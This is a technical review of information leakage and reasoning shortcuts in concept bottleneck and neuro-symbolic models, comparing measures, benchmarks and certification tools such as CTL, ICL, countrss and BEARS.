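The numerator is the information that the two scores share beyond what the true concepts share, and the denominator scales it by the entropies of the scores. Suppose a second concept, instead of the label, determines whether the first score takes the higher or lower value in the table. The second concept is another independent coin flip, and its own unit predicts it exactly. The two scores then share one bit, although the true concepts share none. The first score has four equally likely values and an entropy of two bits, and the second has an entropy of one bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. However, a positive ICL does not prove that one score reveals the other concept. Two scores that both rise slightly in bright sunlight also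 share information, even if neither helps predict the true value of the other concept.

For real models, researchers must estimate these quantities from a finite set of continuous scores. Moreau and colleagues replace each observed score with a small Gaussian curve that narrows as the number of examples grows. For the table above, their formula would give a CTL of about 0.35 with 1,000 examples and 0.69 with 10,000, although the true value is 1. If the gap between the paired scores were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimate with 10,000 examples would be about 0.01, even though a flexible aggregator could still recover the label from the smaller gap. Published leakage values are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same estimator and similar amounts of data.

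Even an exact CTL can miss leakage, because an extractor may lose some of the information a concept should carry about the label and gain an equal amount it should not carry, which leaves a difference of zero.

### What rounding removes

Rounding the scores in the table turns 0.9 and 0.8 into 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 into 0. The rounded score then equals the true concept, so CTL falls from 1 to 0, and no aggregator can predict the label better than chance. The same holds for any set of concepts that are all correct after rounding, because the aggregator receives what a perfect annotator would supply.

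In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that soft concept values, such as probabilities, can reveal information about the label and other concepts, which an aggregator can exploit. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed "hard" concept models, which pass only rounded values to the aggregator.

Hard concepts can still leak if their errors depend on the label. Suppose a concept is again independent of the label, but its extractor makes two kinds of mistake. When the label is 1, it reports the concept as present in 20% of the images that lack it. When the label is 0, it misses the concept in 20% of the images that have it. The rounded concept is correct 90% of the time, but it is marked present in 60% of images with label 1 and only 40% of those with label 0. Its CTL is about 0.03, which looks negligible.

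The leak adds up over many concepts. If a model has 21 such concepts whose values are independent given the label, a majority vote over them predicts the label correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the true concepts. An average CTL of 0.03 would not show this, because the formula treats each concept separately.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure that would catch it. They define leakage as the model's surplus accuracy over the best possible predictor that sees the true concepts:

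Λ = max(0, accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts).

For the 21 hard concepts, Λ is about 33 percentage points. For the single soft concept in the table, Λ is 50 points with a flexible aggregator and 25 with a weighted sum. Unlike CTL, then, Λ depends on how much of the leaked information the model uses. The second term is hard to estimate because nobody knows the best possible predictor outside artificial tasks. If researchers train a weak substitute, the model's surplus will look too large.

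Kalampalikis and colleagues treat the use of irrelevant concepts as a source of leakage separate from extra information in the scores. Their models block connections between concepts and classes that the designer considers unrelated. This would stop 21 irrelevant concepts from affecting the predicted label, but a leaky score could still pass information through any connection the designer allows.

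### Whether these models ever had a bottleneck

In 2021, the evidence for leakage consisted of warnings about particular models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* had shown that an accurate concept need not depend only on its own features, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed that an aggregator could use extra information carried by soft scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The standard objective rewards each component of the concept layer for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else, so a component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. The layer therefore need not be a bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense, which requires discarding information.

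To test how much extra information remains, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict a withheld property n from the true concepts c alone, and another to predict it from both c and the model's internal representation z. The difference between the two classifiers gives the uncertainty reduction ratio, I(n; z | c)/H(n), which is the share of the uncertainty about n that z removes beyond what c explains.

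The table shows results for two of the paper's five datasets. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, and the task is to identify the object's shape from concepts that predict it only weakly. In the bird data, the models received twelve groups of attributes, and fifteen others were withheld.

| Model | Withheld information, robot arm | Label accuracy, robot arm | Withheld information, birds | Label accuracy, birds |
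|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive model with a bottleneck after the representation | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal concept bottleneck model, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the robot-arm images, every concept model predicted every concept correctly, but the standard model reached 99.9% label accuracy and the autoregressive model only 24.2%. The standard model's accuracy therefore cannot come from the true concept values alone. About three quarters of its labels depend on information that the concepts were not supposed to carry, which is the problem from the coin example occurring in a trained network.

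The ratio is nearly the same for these two models, at 28.1% and 28.2%. Almudévar and colleagues compute it from the internal representation, but the autoregressive model restricts the information at a later stage. A high ratio shows that the representation contains extra information, which may never reach the aggregator.

A second measurement covered withheld properties that were irrelevant to the task, such as the orientation of the scene in Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered rooms. The concept bottleneck model still retained 7.4% of the uncertainty-reducing information about such properties on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. Information can therefore leak even when it doesn't help with the task, and the reason may be that the network fails to discard it.

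The minimal model in the last row adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the component towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the coin example, this would draw the scores 0.9 and 0.8 together, erasing the difference that revealed the label. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% under the strongest penalty. Label accuracy fell by about four points on the birds and 75 on the robot arm. Almudévar and colleagues regard this as a sign of success, because the lost accuracy had depended on information other than the concepts.

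The argument about the training objective is convincing, and the robot-arm results show how large the effect can be. The bird results are much less clear. The minimal model reduced the withheld information from 3.8% to 2.4%, but the reported uncertainty on each figure was about one percentage point.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Most real concept lists are incomplete, so an aggregator that receives only the listed concepts will make mistakes that an ordinary network would avoid. For example, it cannot reliably identify reptiles if "scales" is missing from the list. Few people would accept a much less accurate model for the sake of its explanations.

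The proposal calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part C̄_i that expresses the concept and a residual R_i that holds everything else. The first condition, sufficiency, concerns all the residuals R together:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Here X is the input, Y the label and C the set of true concepts. The right-hand side is the information about the label that the input contains but the listed concepts lack, and the residuals must preserve nearly all of it. The second condition, localisation, requires a concept's contribution to predicting the label to be in C̄_i, the part a user would overwrite when correcting the concept. In the coin example, the score would have to become two numbers, one for the concept and one for the hidden label. To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label error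 after replacing all predicted concepts with their true values.

The main test used a bird task with 22 concepts, too few to identify the species. A hybrid model had the 22 concept units and 500 additional units with no assigned meaning, and Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independent bottleneck, whose aggregator learns from the true concept labels:

| Quantity | Hybrid model with the added training term | Independent bottleneck |
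|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept detection (ROC-AUC, where 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Average overlap with the independent bottleneck's five largest weights per class | 4.31 of 5 | 4.45 of 5, for a second independent model |

The last row is meant to show that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the model without leakage does. Without the added training term, the overlap fell to 2.01. The hybrid model also responded well to corrections, whereas some other leaky models hardly responded. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that this unresponsiveness is a real danger of leakage.

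These results refute the claim that leakage always damages the properties people usually measure, but they are weaker evidence about the explanation as a whole. Five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones together change the outcome, and the accuracy gap of almost 26 points suggests that the additional units determine a large share of the predictions. For those birds, a list of the most important concepts omits what determined the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but points out that a model without leakage could explain no more and would be wrong more often.

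Almudévar and colleagues measure whether the representation contains information the concepts don't account for. Espinosa Zarlenga measures whether labels and concepts are accurate, whether corrections help, and whether the largest weights look familiar. So the hybrid model could do badly on the first measure and well on all the others without contradiction.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as "leakage". Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in the 500 additional units as leakage, but Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt such side channels because they can legitimately raise accuracy above what the concepts allow. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work add a separate component for task-relevant information, so that the named concepts can stay free of it. Both sides would thus accept a model whose concept units encode only their concepts, with any other information in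 an openly labelled component. They disagree more about models that mix concept information with other information in a single score, as most existing models do.

Keeping the remaining information in separate residuals does not show which leakage is harmful. Suppose the images of one class carry a watermark. The watermark is part of the input X and predicts the label, so it contributes to I(Y; X | C), and the sufficiency condition requires the residuals to preserve it. The condition would also require them to preserve the shape of a bird's beak if the concept list omitted that shape. It applies equally to the watermark and the beak because both predict the label in the available data. Espinosa Zarlenga recognises that leakage may encourage such shortcuts and may cause failures when the data change, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to resolve it.

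Telling harmful leakage from harmless leakage requires knowledge from outside the data set, for instance that future images will not have watermarks. A developer could test the model on images from another source, but a failure would not show which part of the residual caused it. No accepted measure yet separates the two within one model.

### A benchmark with a known rule

These disputes are hard to settle with photographs, because the true concepts are uncertain and nobody knows the rule that connects them to the label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using artificial data. One of its tasks is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The generator can draw 7,680 different robots from nine body parts, and a known formula uses the parts to calculate the probability of each type. A model given the correct value of every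 part would predict the type correctly 99% of the time.

The most relevant version of the task has a realistically incomplete concept list. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are flat or pointed, but the list's only foot concepts are the six specific shapes in the training data. The test data include four more shapes. A robot with one of these new shapes has "no" for every foot concept, so even perfect concept values cannot show whether its feet are pointed.

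Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four designs on this version. They also tested whether the models rely on the detail in their scores. For selected robots, they replaced some of a model's concept predictions with those predictions rounded to yes or no. The replacement doesn't change any concept's rounded value, so any loss of accuracy must come from the information that rounding removed or from how the model handles a replaced concept.

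| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in label accuracy after the model receives its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either formula, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label directly from an encoding of the image until a user corrects something. Its concept scores therefore need not carry extra information, and the formulas examine only those scores. The model loses accuracy in the rounding test because replacing any concept score makes it switch to predicting from the concepts. A developer who chose the design with the lowest leakage would have picked one whose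 concepts do not explain its initial predictions.

The standard model shows the reverse. Its scores contain some leakage, but its accuracy does not change, because its aggregator was trained on true yes-or-no labels and so never learned to use the extra detail. The leakage values come from a single training run and may shift, but they are enough to show that low leakage does not imply that a model uses the concepts as intended.

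A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, and these embeddings can contain information that the model makes little use of. In a further experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell flat from pointed feet using the model's foot embeddings. When they trained and tested it on robots with new foot shapes, it was right more than 99% of the time, so the embeddings contained the missing concept. When they trained it on familiar foot shapes and tested it on new ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four runs. The model's own aggregator had also seen only the familiar shapes, and it made little use of the information. Such leakage doesn't help the user, but it would still count against the model on any measure of information content.

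The benchmark's other task, checking Sudoku boards, shows a different weakness of concept accuracy as a test. Each board has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain the digits 1 to 9. Reducing the image resolution lowered average concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. The second figure matters more than the average when a rule requires every concept to hold.

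Skirzyński and colleagues caution that artificial tasks simplify real ones, and they intend the benchmark for diagnosing faults, not ranking models. The mechanism should still carry over to real tasks, because any model with a direct path from image to label can score well on CTL and ICL, whatever the data.

### The right value from the wrong evidence

The "red light" unit that responds to brake lights instead of traffic lights would still output the true values if the two always coincided in the available data. Concept accuracy would be 100%, CTL and ICL would both be zero, and rounding would change nothing. These measures only compare values with other values, so they cannot show where in the image a value came from.

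The two faults can occur separately. A "wing colour" score might depend only on the wing's pixels and still leak the species, because it varies slightly with the feather pattern. The brake-light unit has only the other fault, since it leaks nothing in the available data.

A developer can expose wrong evidence by finding examples in which the concept appears without its usual companion, such as a red light with no cars in front of it, or the companion appears without the concept. These examples may be rare, which is often why the extractor learned the wrong cue. If 20 of 1,000 frames show either brake lights or a red light but not both, a unit that detects only brake lights still has 98% accuracy, and a developer would probably blame the errors on poor visibility.

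The other way is to alter parts of the image that should not affect the concept, as Raman and colleagues did in their locality tests. They used three measures, each with a different kind of change, and linked the failures to extractors that cannot always separate different concepts.

A locality test needs careful interpretation. If erasing the brake lights lowers the "red light" score from 0.95 to 0.10, the unit clearly depends on them. If the score falls only to 0.90, the concept keeps its value, and the unnatural patch left by the editing could have caused the small change. Context is also reasonable evidence in some scenes. When a truck hides half of the traffic light, a careful human driver would consider the brake lights too. Whether the extractor has a fault then depends on what it does when the light is fully visible, so a test that averages over all images may mislead.

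Part-prototype networks explain a prediction by matching a patch of the new image with a patch from a training image. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) points out that the network computes similarity in its internal space, where two patches can be close without looking alike to a person. One experiment with ProtoPNet used deliberately designed changes to images, and another used ordinary JPEG compression. Both could lead the network to similarity judgements that made no sense to a viewer. The JPEG result is more worrying for everyday use because compression differs between cameras and websites even when no one is attacking the model.

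The architecture adds to the problem because each position in the network's internal grid combines information from a large area of the image, which in deep networks may be nearly all of it. The highlighted patch marks the best match on the grid, but pixels far outside the patch can contribute to that match. The patch-limited bird model of Saralajew and colleagues avoids this ambiguity but still detected body concepts from the head. Knowing exactly which pixels the model used therefore helps a developer find the fault but does not stop the extractor from learning it.

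### Measuring either fault without concept labels

CTL, ICL and surplus accuracy all require the true concept values, which most data sets lack. The shortage is greatest for models that take their concepts from a vision-language model, since developers choose this approach to avoid labelling concepts.

Leakage in such models has a simple mathematical cause. The vision-language model turns an image into an embedding z, a list of d numbers, and each concept phrase into another list of the same length. Stacking the k phrase embeddings as the rows of a matrix V gives the concept scores Vz, and the aggregator applies weights w to obtain the class score wᵀVz. If the rows of V span the whole space, which requires k ≥ d, then for any classifier that applies weights u directly to the image embedding, some w satisfies Vᵀw = u. The concept model can then copy that classifier exactly, whatever the concepts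 are called. This is why the random projections that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested could be so accurate.

A user may find that a model recognises cats partly through vehicle concepts such as "doors", as Wang and Paschke (2026) describe in *Concept Flow Models*. They build on the number of effective concepts, a measure that needs no concept labels and is the average number of concepts a model uses to predict each class. Their design arranges the classes in a tree, so each decision uses only a small set of concepts and an image of a cat should never reach the vehicle branch.

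Using fewer concepts limits how much of the embedding the aggregator can reconstruct, but it doesn't rule out leakage. The coin example has only one concept, yet it has the highest possible CTL.

A model can also supply the missing labels. Moreau and colleagues used similarity scores from pretrained networks as the true concept values for a collection of news articles with photographs. They found that poorly detected concepts leaked more and that concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. But any leakage in the labelling network becomes part of the supposed truth. If that network gives "stadium" a higher score for every sports article, whatever the photograph shows, this information enters I(c; y), and the formula subtracts it as if it were legitimate.

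The rounding test of Skirzyński and colleagues is more promising because it needs only task labels. They applied it to three sets of concepts that automated tools had chosen or labelled, using a version of the standard design that takes its concept scores from a vision-language model. Replacing those scores with their rounded values lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 11 points, which is direct evidence that it relied on detail beyond the yes-or-no values. However, the test cannot detect leakage through label-dependent errors, because rounding leaves those errors in place. For models with embeddings, it also cannot separate the loss of leaked information from the effect of inserting an unfamiliar embedding.

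Testing for wrong evidence requires even more, because a concept label does not show which part of each image is relevant. Someone has to mark that region before a locality test can be run, or before an extractor can be penalised for using other parts of the image. Some concepts, such as "crowded" or "medium-sized", have no clear region to mark. Segmentation models can outline visible objects automatically, but using them assumes that they recognise the concept correctly, and a segmentation model trained on similar photographs may have learned the same coincidences as the extractor it is supposed to check.

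## Tests for concept errors and what each one misses

Some tests for concept errors need only a description of the task, so a developer can run them before training a model. Others examine a trained model, either by comparing its concepts with concept labels or, if there are no labels, by comparing several models with each other. A model can do well on one test and badly on another because each test finds only some kinds of error.

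### Counting shortcuts before training

The formula for counting shortcuts requires no trained model, but most real tasks have too many maps to check one by one. In 2024, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduced countrss, a tool that counts shortcuts without checking every map. The tool is part of rsbench, a suite of eight tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving that comes with rules, data and measures of concept quality.

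The developer gives countrss the possible values of each concept, the concept combinations in the training data, and the rule, written as a logical formula. The tool represents a map as a grid of yes-or-no entries that records which learned value each true value becomes. It requires that each true value become exactly one learned value and that each training combination still give the correct label after the map is applied. Every grid that meets both conditions is a label-preserving map, so counting these maps means counting the solutions of a logical formula, a standard problem with efficient solvers.

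Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the stopping rule. A grid that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" meets the conditions, but one that keeps the lights and turns every pedestrian into "no pedestrian" fails them, because the car would then drive on when someone crosses at a green light.

The counts for two rules on three bits, AND and XOR, show how much depends on the training data. AND gives 1 only if all three bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of bits are 1.

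| Training data | Label-preserving maps, AND | Label-preserving maps, XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One combination with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One combination with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

These numbers include the correct map. The search covers all six orders of the three bits, and each bit can be kept, flipped, or replaced with a constant 0 or 1, which gives 6 · 4³ = 384 candidate maps. With complete data, only the six reorderings leave AND's output unchanged. XOR's output also stays the same when any two bits are flipped, so each order has four options (no flips or one of three pairs), for 24 maps in total.

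For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter. It adds random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the few that are left, and scales up the result. If 40 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 40 · 2¹⁰, or about 41,000. The user chooses a tolerance and a probability, and the estimate is within that tolerance of the true count with at least that probability.

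The guarantee covers only the maps included in the search. An unrestricted extractor has 65,535 shortcuts for the XOR of three bits, but the search above finds only 23 because it assumes that each learned bit depends on a single true bit. Marconato and colleagues note that the formula would be far too large for current solvers without an assumption of this kind. The restriction rules out the shortcut used by the car that stops for the wrong reason, because its "red light" unit responds to two true concepts. For the stopping rule, the restricted search finds one shortcut, which swaps lights and pedestrians exactly, whereas an unrestricted extractor has 26. The restricted count is therefore a minimum for a network that receives the whole dashcam frame.

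### Certifying that no shortcut exists

Takemura and colleagues developed a procedure for a simpler question, whether a task has any shortcuts at all. Its inputs are the network's output units, the concept names, the constraints that the rule and data impose, and the intended assignment of units to names. The procedure has three steps:

1. Check that the intended assignment satisfies every constraint. If it does not, the rule or the data contain a mistake.
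2. Exclude the intended assignment and search for another one that satisfies the constraints.
3. If there is none, declare the task free of shortcuts. Otherwise, list the alternatives.

The search uses Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming that can list every solution to a set of rules. Takemura and colleagues prove that the procedure always gives the right answer for one-to-one assignments, in which no two units share a name.

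Showing that a task has no shortcuts is generally much harder than showing that it has one. Anyone can quickly check a proposed shortcut against the constraints, but there may be no short proof that none exists. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so researchers do not expect an algorithm that is fast on every task. Adding constraints that fix the meaning of particular units can remove shortcuts, but finding the smallest sufficient set from a given list is NP-hard.

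The procedure ran on versions of all eight rsbench tasks and stopped after 10,000 alternatives. Six of them show the range of results:

| Task | Output units | One-to-one shortcuts | Shortcuts if units may share a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Four sums of digits from 0 to 4 (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 1 | 35 |
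| Shapes and colours of 3D objects | 8 | 5,759 | at least 10,000 |
| Real driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The MNIST-Half row shows what a certificate can miss. The training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. No other one-to-one reading of the digits satisfies all four, so the task passes. But a model that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 also gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The certificate covers only one-to-one readings, and this one reads both 2 and 4 as 3.

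Trained networks often make this kind of error. The even-and-odd task has 34 shortcuts that merge digits and one that is one-to-one. On this task, DeepProbLog used on average only about four of the ten digits in the rsbench experiments. Takemura and colleagues restrict the search to one-to-one mappings on the grounds that each unit should correspond to exactly one concept. This is reasonable for the intended solution but does not stop training from finding another. A developer who wants a certificate that also excludes merged concepts should run the procedure without the one-to-one condition, as Takemura and colleagues did for the last column.

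The driving result also may not hold for the full training set, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for the non-digit tasks. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero on a few examples would also hold for the full data, but a large count might fall. The run on BDD-OIA took about half a second only because it stopped at 10,000 alternatives. The largest task that the procedure searched completely had ten units, so this timing is not evidence that one could certify a driving system with 21 concepts.

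Both tools need a known rule and a known concept list. They test whether a changed set of concepts still gives the right label. Only a rule can determine that, and the list defines which changes are possible. countrss also requires each combination of concepts to have one correct label, and it covers every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, the only one with real road scenes. A concept bottleneck model learns its aggregator during training, so there is no rule to examine beforehand. A developer could run the count on the trained aggregator, but if that aggregator is wrong, the result would describe shortcuts for the wrong rule.

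### Comparing concepts with their labels

A developer with concept labels can measure a trained model's concept errors directly. Accuracy is a poor metric for rare concepts. If 2% of frames contain a pedestrian, a "pedestrian" unit that never fires is right 98% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting pedestrians is zero.

A confusion matrix gives more detail by counting how often each true value (row) occurs with each predicted value (column). Separate matrices for "red light" and "pedestrian" would show that the faulty car reports red lights that aren't there and misses pedestrians, but not that both errors happen in the same scenes. A joint matrix would show that the car labels scenes with only a pedestrian as having only a red light. However, joint matrices grow quickly with the number of concepts, and one for the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA would have about two million rows.

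The collapse measure in rsbench reduces the joint table to one number:

collapse = 1 − p/m.

Here p is the number of distinct concept vectors the model predicts, and m is the number of distinct vectors among the true and predicted ones combined. For a concept with many values, such as a digit, one can count its values instead of whole vectors. On a test set with all four combinations of lights and pedestrians, the faulty car predicts only (0,0) and (1,0), so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

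Suppose another car has swapped the two concepts, so that its "red light" unit fires only for pedestrians and its "pedestrian" unit only for red lights. It still predicts all four vectors, so its collapse is 1 − 4/4 = 0, the same as for a perfect extractor. An ambulance that reused this extractor to ignore red lights would drive at a lone pedestrian, like the ambulance with the faulty extractor. The collapse measure misses every clean swap because it depends only on how many vectors the model uses, not on what they stand for.

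The rsbench experiments from 2024 contain examples of both kinds of error. F1 scores are out of 100:

| Task and model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-and-odd sums, DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Simulated driving (SDD-OIA), DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 0.86 |
| XOR of four bits, DeepProbLog | 99 | 47 | 0.01 |
| Equations with eight digits, DeepProbLog | 73 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |

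For the XOR of four bits, the low collapse and poor concepts are consistent with a model that flips bits without merging them. Flipping an even number of bits preserves the label. Six of the eight ways to do this, counting no flips, flip exactly two bits, which would make half the concepts wrong. DeepProbLog's concept accuracy was 51%.

The measure can also miss a collapse if the model makes a few stray predictions. If a model reads nearly every digit as a 4 but predicts each of the other nine digits once in ten thousand images, its collapse is zero. This might explain the result on the equations, where DeepProbLog identified 11% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing. But a model that thoroughly mixed up the digits would get the same values, and only the confusion matrix could distinguish the two cases.

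Marconato and colleagues say that a major drawback of all these measures is that they need concept annotations. The collapse measure requires fewer annotations than the others, because its formula uses only the set of true values that occur, not the true value in each image. Someone who knows that a test set contains all ten digits can see, without labeling any images, that a model uses only four of them. But with 21 driving concepts, hardly anyone would know which combinations occur.

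The labels can be wrong too. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. Six had annotator errors or uncertainty in their concept labels, and five were missing some values. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect extractor scores only 95%, and one that has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes could score higher.

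### Trying the concepts under another rule

A developer without concept labels can turn the ambulance example into a test by reusing the extractor under a second rule and checking the predictions against the new task labels. rsbench supports this test with SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same concepts as BDD-OIA. The generator picks an action, then picks concepts that lead to it, and then renders a matching scene.

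Under the ambulance's emergency rule, DeepProbLog's label F1 fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. Their concept F1 scores were similar, at 49 and 46 respectively, so those scores alone would not have predicted that DeepProbLog would lose almost twice as much. The loss depends on whether the new rule uses the concepts that a model gets wrong.

A pass is therefore limited evidence that the concepts are correct. A model that swaps two concepts will still pass if the second rule treats them alike, as the stopping rule does. Each additional rule can expose more errors, but someone has to write it and collect correct labels for it. A failure also does not identify the faulty concept, and accuracy could fall because the scenes are harder to recognise than the training images.

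### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models to high label accuracy and compare their concepts. If the task has many shortcuts, different training runs may learn different ones. For example, one driving model might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Both stop correctly, but their concepts differ whenever only a pedestrian or only a red light is present.

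To measure the disagreement on an image x, one averages the concept probabilities p_j of the r models and computes the entropy of the result:

H( (1/r) Σ_j p_j(C | x) ).

If half of the models are certain of "red light only" and the other half are certain of "pedestrian only", the entropy of their averaged prediction is one bit. If all the models are certain of the same answer, it is zero. The entropy is also one bit if every model gives each of these two answers a probability of one half, as they might in fog. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models removes this shared doubt and leaves only the disagreement.

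Disagreement on clear images shows that the labels do not determine the concepts, but not which model is wrong or whether any is right. Agreement is even weaker evidence. Marconato and colleagues point out that all optimal models must agree if a task has no shortcuts, but that models may also agree when it has shortcuts.

Suppose a task has two possible groundings, one of them wrong, and a training run is equally likely to produce either. Five models will all agree in 1 case out of 16, and in half of those cases they will all be wrong. If the wrong grounding is easier to learn and 90% of runs produce it, all five will agree on it 59% of the time. Training more models of the same kind barely helps, since they share the bias that caused the error. The same problem arises if brake lights always accompany red lights in the data and are easier to detect. Every model could respond to brake lights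 instead of red lights, and they would still agree on every available image.

The comparison also requires concepts to have the same names in all models. A fixed rule provides this, but with learned aggregators, two equally good models could appear to disagree completely because one has inverted or reordered its units. Part-prototype networks have no common names, so someone would first have to match each prototype in one network with a counterpart in the other.

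### Searching for the disagreement with BEARS

Ordinary training runs may all find the same shortcut, so *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) adds a reason for them to differ. BEARS replaces the single extractor with an ensemble, usually of five to ten extractors. Training has three aims:

- Each extractor must produce the correct labels under the fixed rule.
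- An additional loss term rewards the extractors for predicting different concepts from each other.
- An entropy term rewards them for spreading probability over more concept values.

The model then averages the concept probabilities of all extractors. High entropy in this average marks concepts that the task labels don't determine. None of this requires concept labels.

MNIST-Half shows what the ensemble should find. If the model can only read digits as values from 0 to 4, exactly three readings satisfy the four sums:

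| Digit in the image | Correct reading | Shortcut 1 | Shortcut 2 | Ideal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits |

The last column assumes that the ensemble gives each reading the same weight. It would then be certain about 0 and 1, which the labels determine, and uncertain about the other three digits. It would still get every sum right, because each of its members does. An ordinary extractor learns only one of these readings and may be fully certain of it. In the experiments, BEARS was more uncertain than ordinary DeepProbLog about the digits that shortcuts affect.

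The evaluation covered three neuro-symbolic architectures with and without BEARS, and compared BEARS with other methods for estimating uncertainty. It measured F1 scores and expected calibration error, averaged over five training runs. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, calculated across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A model that is 99% confident in every digit but identifies only 6% of them correctly has a calibration error of 0.93.

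The existing predictors were overconfident about concepts affected by shortcuts, and BEARS reduced this overconfidence on all the tasks. BEARS does not need concept labels, but the researchers needed them to measure the improvement. A developer without labels therefore cannot check how well the method's uncertainty matches the actual errors.

A low calibration error does not mean that the concepts are right. In a task where the correct reading and its exact reverse fit the labels equally well, an ideal ensemble gives every bit a probability of one half, which is calibrated but gives no information about the bit's value. High entropy also does not prove that an ordinary model has learned the wrong concept. It shows only that the labels permit more than one reading, and the extra loss term pushes extractors towards shortcuts that ordinary training might never choose.

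### Why independent concepts cannot express the right doubt

Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat concepts as independent given the image, so they cannot represent the required uncertainty. For these predictors, training a single extractor to be less certain cannot replace an ensemble, even though it would take less compute.

Take the XOR of two bits and an image whose true bits are (1,0). If one classifier reads both bits, the labels cannot show whether it has flipped them, so an extractor that is aware of this should give (1,0) and (0,1) a probability of one half each. With independent bits, all four pairs get the same probability instead:

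| Learned concepts | Label | Desired probability | Probability with independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) give the wrong label, and changing the probabilities of the bits does not solve the problem. If the bits have probabilities a and b of being 1, the probability of the wrong label is

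ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Both terms must be zero for a perfect prediction, so either a = 1 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 1. The extractor is fully certain in both cases.

The stopping rule allows slightly more doubt. An independent extractor predicts "stop" with certainty if (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0, where a and b are now the probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian. It can be unsure about the pedestrian as long as it is certain of the red light, or vice versa. It cannot be certain that one of them is present while being unsure which, and this is the doubt that would warn a user about the faulty car. Marconato and colleagues report that van Krieken and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that, for most aggregators, the independence assumption prevents models from being aware of their shortcuts.

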